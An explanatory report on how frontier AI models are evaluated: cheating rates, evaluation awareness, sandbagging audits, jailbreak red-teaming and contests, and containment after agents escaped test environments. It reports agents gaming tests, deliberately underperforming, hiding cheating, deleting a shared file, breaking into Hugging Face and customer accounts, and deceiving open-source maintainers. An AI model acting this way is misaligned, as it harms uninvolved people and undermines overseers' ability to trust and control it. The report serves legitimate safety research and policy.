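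In December, the security company Gray Swan published rates for 20 models from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from a Ukrainian news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

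| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the first two may be due to a handful of runs, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for that. Even so, a tester can't use these rates to correct a score on a different test. Gray Swan's scenarios include office-like work, which tempts an agent in different ways than a hacking exercise with a hidden answer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

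A model's behaviour can change sharply with the setting. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the surrounding security infrastructure in OpenAI's tests. But in different simulations that AISI ran in September, it carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Other agents can also influence how a model behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave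 in a team.

Testers can make cheating easier to detect by building known loopholes into tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with command-line tasks, and a computer automatically detects when a model uses one of the loopholes. No person or AI judge has to interpret the record, but a capable model may find a loophole that nobody planted.

For existing tests, someone has to check the transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues read several hundred by hand and found that their AI judge missed cheating in long ones. They added an automatic search for suspicious commands, had the AI judge review disputed cases again, and sent those still unresolved to a person. At ten minutes each, reading all of the roughly 1,000 transcripts from a METR evaluation would take one person about four working weeks, longer than METR usually needs for the whole evaluation.

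### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the test environment. Hiding a test from a model is difficult. In April 2026 AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

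The simplest way to detect evaluation awareness is to look for signs of it in a model's reasoning. Such signs can establish that the model suspected a test, but their absence proves little, since models also cheat without writing about it. Testers can instead run the same task once as an obvious exercise and once as an ordinary piece of work, then compare the results. A difference may indicate evaluation awareness, but the change of setting may also have made the task easier or harder.

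A model that recognises it is being tested doesn't always score lower, since it may try harder. The danger for a capability evaluation is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. To detect this, testers can search the transcripts for odd mistakes, try prompts that might improve the model's performance, or use a probe, a simple classifier that checks the model's internal activity for signs of deception. They can also train the model on the task and see whether its score jumps.

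### AISI's auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which AISI tested these methods with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a much weaker model unless the input contained a secret trigger. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The team did not train the other three to underperform, but it gave two of them strange habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

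A second team had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, without knowing how many were. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. It classified one of the five models correctly. The testers strongly suspected all three models that were not sandbagging. They concluded that only Cedar was fit for release, but Cedar was one of the two sandbagging models.

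In the second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct demonstration raised its scores so much that the testers recognised it as a sandbagger. They also cleared one innocent model. But they ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises and dropped their earlier suspicion of it. They finished with two correct answers out of five.

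Coin tosses would get two or fewer of the five models right half the time. With so few models and only one team of testers, the game can't give a reliable detection rate. But it shows that experienced researchers can spend weeks of combined work on the problem and still clear a model they should have flagged.

The probes did better than the testers' reading of transcripts. They indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers across many tasks, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the testers did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. When the researchers later tried training more widely, a single correct demonstration of the relevant task restored both sandbaggers to full performance. Training on other tasks did not work, nor did training the models not to refuse.

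This kind of training was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it, because it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. This matters less for a capability evaluation, because a tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train it and use the higher score without establishing whether it had been sandbagging.

Applying this to frontier models is difficult for two reasons. First, Taylor and colleagues trained the sandbagging into their models, and they warn that a model that underperforms because of its own goals could be harder to restore. Second, someone has to supply a correct demonstration. In the game, Claude Opus 4.1 provided the demonstrations, and it was stronger than any of the models being tested. The most capable model has no stronger model to learn from, and demonstrating a task that takes an expert a week takes at least a week of an expert's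 time. For some of the most dangerous tasks, nobody may know a correct solution.

Readers of Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon need to know how Google looked for sandbagging, because the auditing game suggests that finding nothing wrong in transcripts is weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging.

### Whether more testing still helps

More of the same testing is often pointless if models cheat, recognise tests and might hide their abilities. Running 100 times as many exercises would shrink the margin of error on GPT-5.4's 43% score from about 20 points to two, but the score could still drop to 9% depending on how evaluators count cheating.

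Critics have made a related complaint about tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Lynch, who worked on an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail, acknowledges that the researchers closed off the models' other options until the harmful one looked best, but adds that the models could always have accepted being replaced. Such a test can show that a model is capable of blackmail under pressure, but not how often it would do it in normal use, and running more tests under the same pressure would not change that.

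Once someone has read the transcript and ruled out cheating, a success on a test of a dangerous ability is strong evidence that the model has that ability, even if the model detected that it was being tested. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because poor elicitation or sandbagging could explain it. These problems are therefore most serious for attempts to establish an upper bound on what a model can do.

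Reading transcripts provides much of the missing evidence about cheating, and rerunning the test with clearer rules can show what the model does without cheating. Varying the test conditions and training the model on the task make a low score more credible. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to evade even basic monitoring for sandbagging, so a tester who uses all these methods has some reason to trust the result.

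METR's view of GPT-5.6 Sol supports this up to a point. OpenAI's monitoring caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, which METR took as a sign that the monitoring would probably catch more serious problems too. But METR also warned that if a later model showed far fewer faults, it might have learned to evade detection. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% on Gray Swan's test could mean that OpenAI has trained the model to behave better, but a test of visible cheating can't rule out that the model has learned to hide its cheating. METR believes that ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide.

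These checks also take time away from testing. AISI warns that pressure to keep up with faster releases may make it difficult for outside testers to verify their results properly. A tester with only five days may have to choose between running more tasks and examining the runs already done. If the model is known to cheat, the tester will usually learn more from examining those runs.

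## How red-teaming is done by experts, crowds and machines

A model with dangerous abilities may still be safe to release if its safeguards keep attackers from using those abilities. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, add filters that block harmful answers, and watch for suspicious accounts. Red-teamers attack these safeguards to test how well they work.

### One exercise, step by step

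OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the testing that the company arranged before it released the GPT-5.6 models in July. It went roughly like this:

1. OpenAI decided what the testers should look for. It asked mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without a redesign for each one. A serious hacking operation takes dozens to hundreds of steps, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for every step would soon find the work too expensive.
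2. It gave the testers access. Four private organisations started on June 3 and worked for over a month. They could see how the safety monitor reasoned and how the filters labelled each message, which real attackers cannot. AISI also got the exact wording of OpenAI's rules.
3. It defined a failure. An attack counted if it produced forbidden answers to several different requests, according to written marking schemes for hacking and biology.
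4. The testers searched for attacks, partly by hand and partly with software.
5. OpenAI tried the attacks on longer hacking tasks, because a jailbreak can get past the safeguards and still leave the model too impaired to be useful. The best jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search did little damage of this kind. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model.
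6. OpenAI repaired the safeguards. With blocking on, the same jailbreak had at first succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After the repairs it succeeded on none.
7. The testers attacked the repaired system. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. By launch OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the ones AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

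Retesting is easy to cut short. In spring 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final safeguards worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

A retest also has to include harmless requests, because a fix can block legitimate users. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested GPT-6 Astra's biology safeguards, and OpenAI published the results. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

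### What a failed search shows

If 1,000 attempts at a jailbreak all fail, the success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 0.3%. This is weak evidence of how a determined attacker would fare, because such an attacker learns from each refusal and needs to find only one universal jailbreak to get harmful answers repeatedly.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models with several hundred thousand automated prompts, and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found no universal jailbreak for Sol and estimated that an attacker with the same tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. Yet AISI had found universal jailbreaks for the model within hours. The results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI may have fixed those jailbreaks before FAR.AI's test, and AISI could see far more of the safeguards.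 FAR.AI warns that its result doesn't prove the model is safe.

Testers therefore try to measure how hard a flaw is to find and how much harm it could do. They use several measures:

- **Expert time** is the number of hours a skilled person needs to find a universal jailbreak. It depends heavily on the person and their tools.
- **Cost** is what an attacker would have to spend. FAR.AI's figures assume that the attacker uses its toolkit and has little expertise.
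- **Success rate** is the share of attempts that work. It depends on what counts as an attempt, as a contest described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, shows. Its 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of those that participants chose to submit for judging.
- **Severity** is how much harm a jailbreak makes possible. For Astra, OpenAI first assessed how much forbidden help an attack unlocked, then how much of the model's ability survived.

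Testers also define a universal jailbreak differently. FAR.AI requires success on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, while AISI looks for answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Anthropic has published a severity scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. In September OpenAI was working with industry partners on a common rating system.

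### Experts and government teams

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to get the first model to answer forbidden biology questions, using a publicly known flaw. The second model took a new attack and more than seven hours of expert work, about 40 times as much effort. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

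Not all safeguards have improved this much. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team said a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse could take ten minutes for other kinds. Recent models from different developers took from 30 minutes to five hours. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company has put into its defences. It found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

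AISI still needed only hours to break the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026, but this does not necessarily mean that progress has stopped. Those results concern hacking, while the seven-hour figure concerns biology, which companies defend most heavily. The attackers have also improved. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. If attack tools improve as fast as safeguards, experts will need the same number of hours, even though an attacker without those tools will have a harder time.

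The hours also exclude time spent building the tools. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used their own software to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied.

A shortage of skilled people is the main limit on this kind of testing. AISI has only about 100 employees for all its work, from hacking and weapons to political persuasion. OpenAI reports that AISI's test of the company's biology safeguards required a team with expertise in both red-teaming and biosecurity. A red-teamer can see that a model has stopped refusing, but it may take a biologist to judge whether the answer would work. AISI's figures on expert time measure whether the model complied, not whether its information was accurate or a novice could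 use it.

### Contests and bounties

Public contests bring in many more people. Gray Swan, with AISI, ran the largest of 2025 from March 8 to April 6. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by giving out private data or making illicit payments. Nearly 2,000 people were invited to take part, according to DevContentOps' *AI Agents Crumble Under Real-World Attacks* (2025). Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Gal, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the contest, reports that most agents failed within 10 to 100 attempts.

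A smaller contest, which Dziemian and colleagues wrote up in March 2026, dealt with malicious instructions planted in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, a participant generally had to make the agent both do something harmful and hide it from the user. The table compares both contests with Gray Swan's first contest.

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Models | Prizes |
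|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | 631 | 100,000 | not given | 25 | $40,000 |
| March–April 2025 | nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million | 62,000 | 22 | $171,800 |
| Published March 2026 | 464 | 272,000 | 8,648 | 13 | $40,000 |

Contests are cheap, with prizes in both of the later ones coming to about $86 per participant and less than $5 per success. In October 2026 Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge with the largest prize pool so far, according to its *Latest News*.

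Attacks succeeded against every model in the 2026 paper, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 138 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success against Opus 4.5, and about eight against Gemini. The comparison is not quite fair, because most models ran with their reasoning turned off, but Gemini ran with it on. The attackers also had more information than real attackers usually would.

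Successes grew in proportion to attempts until the end, so a longer contest would probably have found many more. A few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. An organiser with only a few very good attackers may therefore learn most by assigning them to the most resistant model.

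Many successful attacks are near-duplicates. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and task, but a version with one word changed would still count. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so the 8,648 successes represent far fewer separate weaknesses. Prizes can encourage this repetition. The 2025 contest paid partly for the number of successes, which gave people a reason to reuse a method that worked, but it also rewarded the first to break a model.

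Participants' experience also affects the scores. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, after participants had practised on other models, which may make the success rate of attacks against it look worse. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their contest every quarter with new scenarios and models, because old attacks soon stop being a fair test.

Crowds are less suited to testing for the most specialised dangers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US pilot, open to the general public, that enrolled 457 people. Such a group can find failures that a small team would not think of, but few of its members could judge a laboratory protocol for a dangerous virus, and showing them one would be irresponsible.

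OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that pay approved researchers for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants must sign non-disclosure agreements, and the companies themselves decide how serious each finding is.

### Legal risk for independent testers

A researcher outside these programmes may have no safe way to report a jailbreak. Trying to get harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies. Security researchers can sometimes rely on a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, so it is unclear whether that promise covers them. OpenAI may also suspend accounts that repeatedly ask for dangerous help,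 and an independent tester's account can look much like an attacker's.

Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he has first-hand experience of the problem but also an interest in the outcome. In an especially bad case in October 2025, his co-author Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

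The bounty programmes' non-disclosure agreements are useful because publishing a jailbreak before the developer fixes it could help criminals. But Anthropic's agreement covers even resolved flaws unless the company consents to disclosure. A researcher who finds that the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor.

Anthropic has a more open arrangement, in which it accepts hacking jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 from anyone, without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers are not paid, but they can tell other affected developers and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Google says disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

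They ask developers to do four things:

- limit non-disclosure agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers
- publish the standard by which they grade jailbreaks, ideally with a right of appeal to an independent expert
- accept reports all year round and for all serious kinds of harm
- share data on jailbreaks and defences with one another

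In the longer term they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and pay researchers from a fund. It would follow the example of CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It could also match duplicate reports that several companies now receive separately. In July 2026 researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but the tool depends on developers choosing to respond.

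These changes would make it easier to report a jailbreak, but none of the four requests is for an explicit safe harbour. A researcher could still face a lawsuit or lose an account for the testing itself. Developers would have to promise separately not to punish good-faith testing, and clearly define what that includes.

### Automated red-teaming

Software can try far more attacks than people can. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. For Astra, OpenAI reports about 200,000 hours for one part of the search, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean less effort, because it is incomplete and OpenAI says its newer attackers use computing more efficiently.

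Automation is especially useful for retesting. Once testers have recorded an attack, software can repeat it, along with many variations, after every update. OpenAI did this with Astra and found no significant return of the old jailbreaks it checked. Retests matter even when two models have similar safeguards. Some of OpenAI's filters read a model's internal activity, which differs between models, so the company has to train them separately for each one. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another.

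Software also lets evaluators compare developers under the same conditions. FAR.AI needed an estimated $58 to find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked across every dangerous subject it tested, and less than $300 to find one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nothing FAR.AI tried worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference of more than a hundredfold can help a government decide which models need closer attention. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety.

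The main weakness of FAR.AI's method is that its software recombines known techniques. It can discover untried combinations, but it may miss a new kind of attack. Testing with a fixed set of old attacks is weaker still. In one of OpenAI's fixed tests, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of high-risk biology jailbreaks and Astra resisted 97.3%. This is a large improvement, but a determined attacker would look for attacks outside the test. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a defence have easily beaten some defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero.

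### Whether automation removes the need for people

The testing of GPT-5.6 suggests that automated search does not replace experts. At $1.50 per processor hour, OpenAI's search would have cost about $1 million, enough to pay an expert for 7,000 hours at $150 an hour, yet AISI's experts kept finding universal jailbreaks. They probably had help from their own software, so this is evidence for combining people and machines. FAR.AI's results also suggest that expertise matters. For some models, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as FAR.AI's standard method did.

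Astra's testing gives some support to the opposite view. Four private organisations, using both human experts and software, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, while OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop working attacks. But OpenAI's red-teamers had better access, because they could see the model's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. The two groups' findings also may not have had to meet the same standard. The result may show the value of better access as much as that of automation.

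OpenAI has also trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, that improves by playing against a defending model. The company says it is particularly strong at planting malicious instructions in material that agents read. Software can often check whether the agent took the harmful action, which gives the attacker clear feedback to learn from. Hacking tasks offer similar feedback, but biology tasks do not, because trying out a set of instructions may be too dangerous.

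Finding more flaws also creates more work. Reading the 8,648 successful attacks from the 2026 contest would take one person about 36 weeks at ten minutes each. Software can sort and grade most of them, but someone still has to decide which ones matter, work out what they have in common and fix the safeguards without blocking too many legitimate users. If people spend 40 hours of a 60-hour testing round searching for attacks, fully automating the search still leaves 20 hours of work, so the round is only three times as fast.

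## Keeping dangerous tests contained

To find out how well an AI agent can hack, testers have to let it run code and use attack tools for hours, often with the developer's filters switched off and sometimes with access to the internet. If the agent goes beyond its task, it can use these tools and this access against people who have nothing to do with the test. Tests of autonomy carry the same danger, because a model that can copy itself to other computers may do so.

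The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) treats a test as higher-risk if the agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or if testers have weakened the model's safeguards. Most of the hacking tests described so far meet both conditions. In the summer of 2026, several organisations lost control of such tests within a few weeks.

### The Hugging Face breach

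OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased prototype escaped their test environment while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. The models had no direct internet access, but they still reached Hugging Face's production database and took solutions to the test from it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder the company had not yet identified gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and report the break-in to the police. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers.

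OpenAI found that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four customer accounts on four other companies' services during the incident. The company withdrew the prototype from research use and asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Hugging Face disclosed the breach 19 days later. Better detection alone would not have prevented the breach, because someone also had to be willing to stop the test.

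The breach spoiled the measurement too, because a score based on stolen answers shows little about how well a model can solve ExploitGym's problems.

### AISI's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The agents did not break out of their test environment; AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters.

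| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the table, Mythos 5 appears more prone to this than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs were not independent. Some agents reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort.

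In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainers, one of whom rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert.

The activity began on July 25. AISI noticed it on July 28 through general security monitoring and stopped all the runs within about an hour. Nobody had been watching the evaluation for this kind of behaviour as it ran.

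AISI had also made mistakes in designing the test. It had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, and errors in some runs made the task appear to have no permitted solution. These mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

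Ordinary mistakes can have similar results. Irregular, the security company that had worked with AISI on token budgets, told the models that they had no internet access. A configuration error had given them access, and the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, as a more obedient model might also have done.

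Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported that models had left test environments and hacked real organisations or websites (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Many researchers at the companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes that summer. This is a guess, but poor monitoring makes it hard to rule out.

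The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to advertise the models' power. That seems unlikely, because the consequences included a police report, a withdrawn prototype and weeks of lost research, and AISI has no model to sell.

### Nine weeks without the riskiest tests

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them:

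- **Internet access.** Staff must now justify access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, and finer network controls limit what an agent can reach.
- **Live monitoring.** Software watches each evaluation as it runs, so that it can flag or block actions outside the task.
- **Test design.** Designers assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the intended solution works.

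On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluations that week. AISI called this the first phase, and some evaluations remained on hold. In August, it had also promised to search its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed.

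AISI lost about nine weeks, or 43 working days, counting from July 28 to the week of October 1. That is more than twice the 20 business days that the EU's code suggests for most evaluations. If hacking time horizons doubled every 2.9 to 4.7 months, as AISI's data implied, the tasks that the best models could complete would have become about 35% to 60% longer in that time.

The timing was especially bad because AISI's most dangerous hacking tests were on hold throughout the four weeks between August 7, when OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical hacking ability, and September 3, when it released the model. Other work continued, including the September simulations in which Astra attacked software supply chains without putting any real project at risk.

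Other testers stopped at around the same time. Irregular paused the evaluations involved in its incident. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and temporarily paused its own, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. When testers use similar set-ups, a weakness found in one can halt much of the world's testing at once.

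By December, AISI had tested models on its hardest simulated network yet, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat it, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). The network, called Zero Energy, imitates a well-defended company and has no planted route for an attacker to find (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Testers can therefore make a test more realistic by improving the target, without giving an agent more freedom on the internet.

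### What containment costs

Cutting off the internet makes a test safer, but a model may then fail because it lacks a tool that a real attacker could download. Testers can copy common tools into the test environment beforehand, but they have to guess which ones the model will need. A restricted or imitation internet may also make it easier for the model to recognise a test. AISI could not establish how far its agents had believed they were in a fictional scenario, so even real internet access may not settle whether a model believes its situation is real.

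Containment also slows research. After the breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code on its research clusters, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers. If the same ratio applied to a hacking evaluation whose runs cost $5,350, monitoring would add about $1,070, which most testers could afford.

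The fixed costs are a bigger problem for small groups. If two engineers spent nine weeks building a secure test environment at $150 an hour each, it would cost $108,000, or about 20 times as much as the runs. Spread over a year's evaluations, that is about $2,200 each for an organisation that carries out 50 and $54,000 each for one that carries out two. Someone also has to be on call whenever the tests run, including at weekends, since Hugging Face's intruder was active over one. Covering every hour of the week takes more than four full-time people.

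Small evaluators can save some of this money by using free software. AISI published a sandboxing toolkit in August 2025 and further parts of its research software in June 2026. But evaluators still have to decide for themselves when an agent should have internet access, and AISI got that decision wrong.

Automated monitoring is cheaper than paying people to watch. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that developers now rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read. In October, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, warned in voluntary guidance against relying on AI monitors alone. Johnson reports that they also called for policies on when to shut down a test, and for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart one.

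People respond slowly, however. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. Its staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in the agents' attack, or about 350 an hour if they were spread evenly over a 48-hour weekend.

Automatic blocking is faster, and Anthropic's new controls can end an evaluation before an unauthorised action takes place. But false alarms can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability. If a monitor wrongly stops one harmless action in 1,000, and a run contains 1,000 actions, about 63% of runs will end early. Testers could have a person review each stop and restart the run, though this would take more staff time.

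Telling the model to behave is easy, but it is not enough. AISI's agents lacked clear limits and Irregular's had false information, so better instructions would probably have helped in both cases. In the Cybench experiment, though, some models still cheated after a stern warning. The Australian agency advises against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and tells testers to practise emergency shutdowns and use credentials that expire quickly.

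Larger testing programmes need better containment than smaller ones. If one run in 1,000 leads to an attack on an outsider, an evaluation with 535 runs has a 41% chance of at least one such attack. With ten times as many runs, the chance is over 99%. A tester who runs ten times as many tests has to cut the risk of each run to a tenth to avoid increasing the danger to outsiders.

### Whether some tests should not be run

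These risks fall on people who never agreed to them, which is a reason not to run some tests at all. The US guidance advises against some such tests, saying developers should use AI systems for red-teaming only where actions outside the task could not harm critical systems. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter sandboxes and monitoring help but can't solve the underlying problem of containing "a thing that is much smarter than you". If Chan is right, testers will at some point have to stop running certain tests on the strongest models, however much they spend on containment.

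Another possibility is to allow the most dangerous tests only in government facilities, which could keep their computers physically separate from outside networks and have security agencies on hand. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's technology chief, as saying that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough". A government laboratory could meet such a standard more easily than a small nonprofit.

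But AISI is a government institute, and its incident came from a decision to allow internet access, which a tester could make anywhere. If all the dangerous tests moved to one place, a single nine-week pause could also halt them all. Developers would still have to contain their models during training, when agents run code and use tools every day. The United States has so far chosen a voluntary approach, and in August the White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

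Refusing to test is also dangerous because a developer may then release a model without knowing what it can do, and criminals who use it will not confine it to a sandbox. This argument is weaker if a safer test could answer the same question. OpenAI based its Critical finding for Astra largely on attacks against a browser and an operating system, which testers can install on isolated machines. Once such a test has shown that a model is dangerous enough to need the strictest safeguards, testing it on the live internet would add little to the decision and could harm someone. A live test is easier to justify when isolated tests give an unclear answer, but that is also when testers know least about what the agent might do.

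## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

How much an outside evaluator can learn about a model depends on what its developer lets them do with it and what the developer tells them about it. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a finished model may be unable to tell whether a low score comes from a lack of ability, a refusal or deliberate underperformance.

### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to give testers and developers a common vocabulary. Each level includes everything in the one before.

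| | Level 1 (black-box) | Level 2 (grey-box) | Level 3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Query it, read its reasoning, try versions without safeguards or from earlier in training | Fine-tune it, see the probabilities it gives to possible next words, see how the filters respond | Inspect and change its internal activity, fine-tune it towards any goal, test the filters separately |
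| Information | Instructions the model runs under, main topics in its training data, how its filters work, brief statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of internal tests, tool settings | Make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
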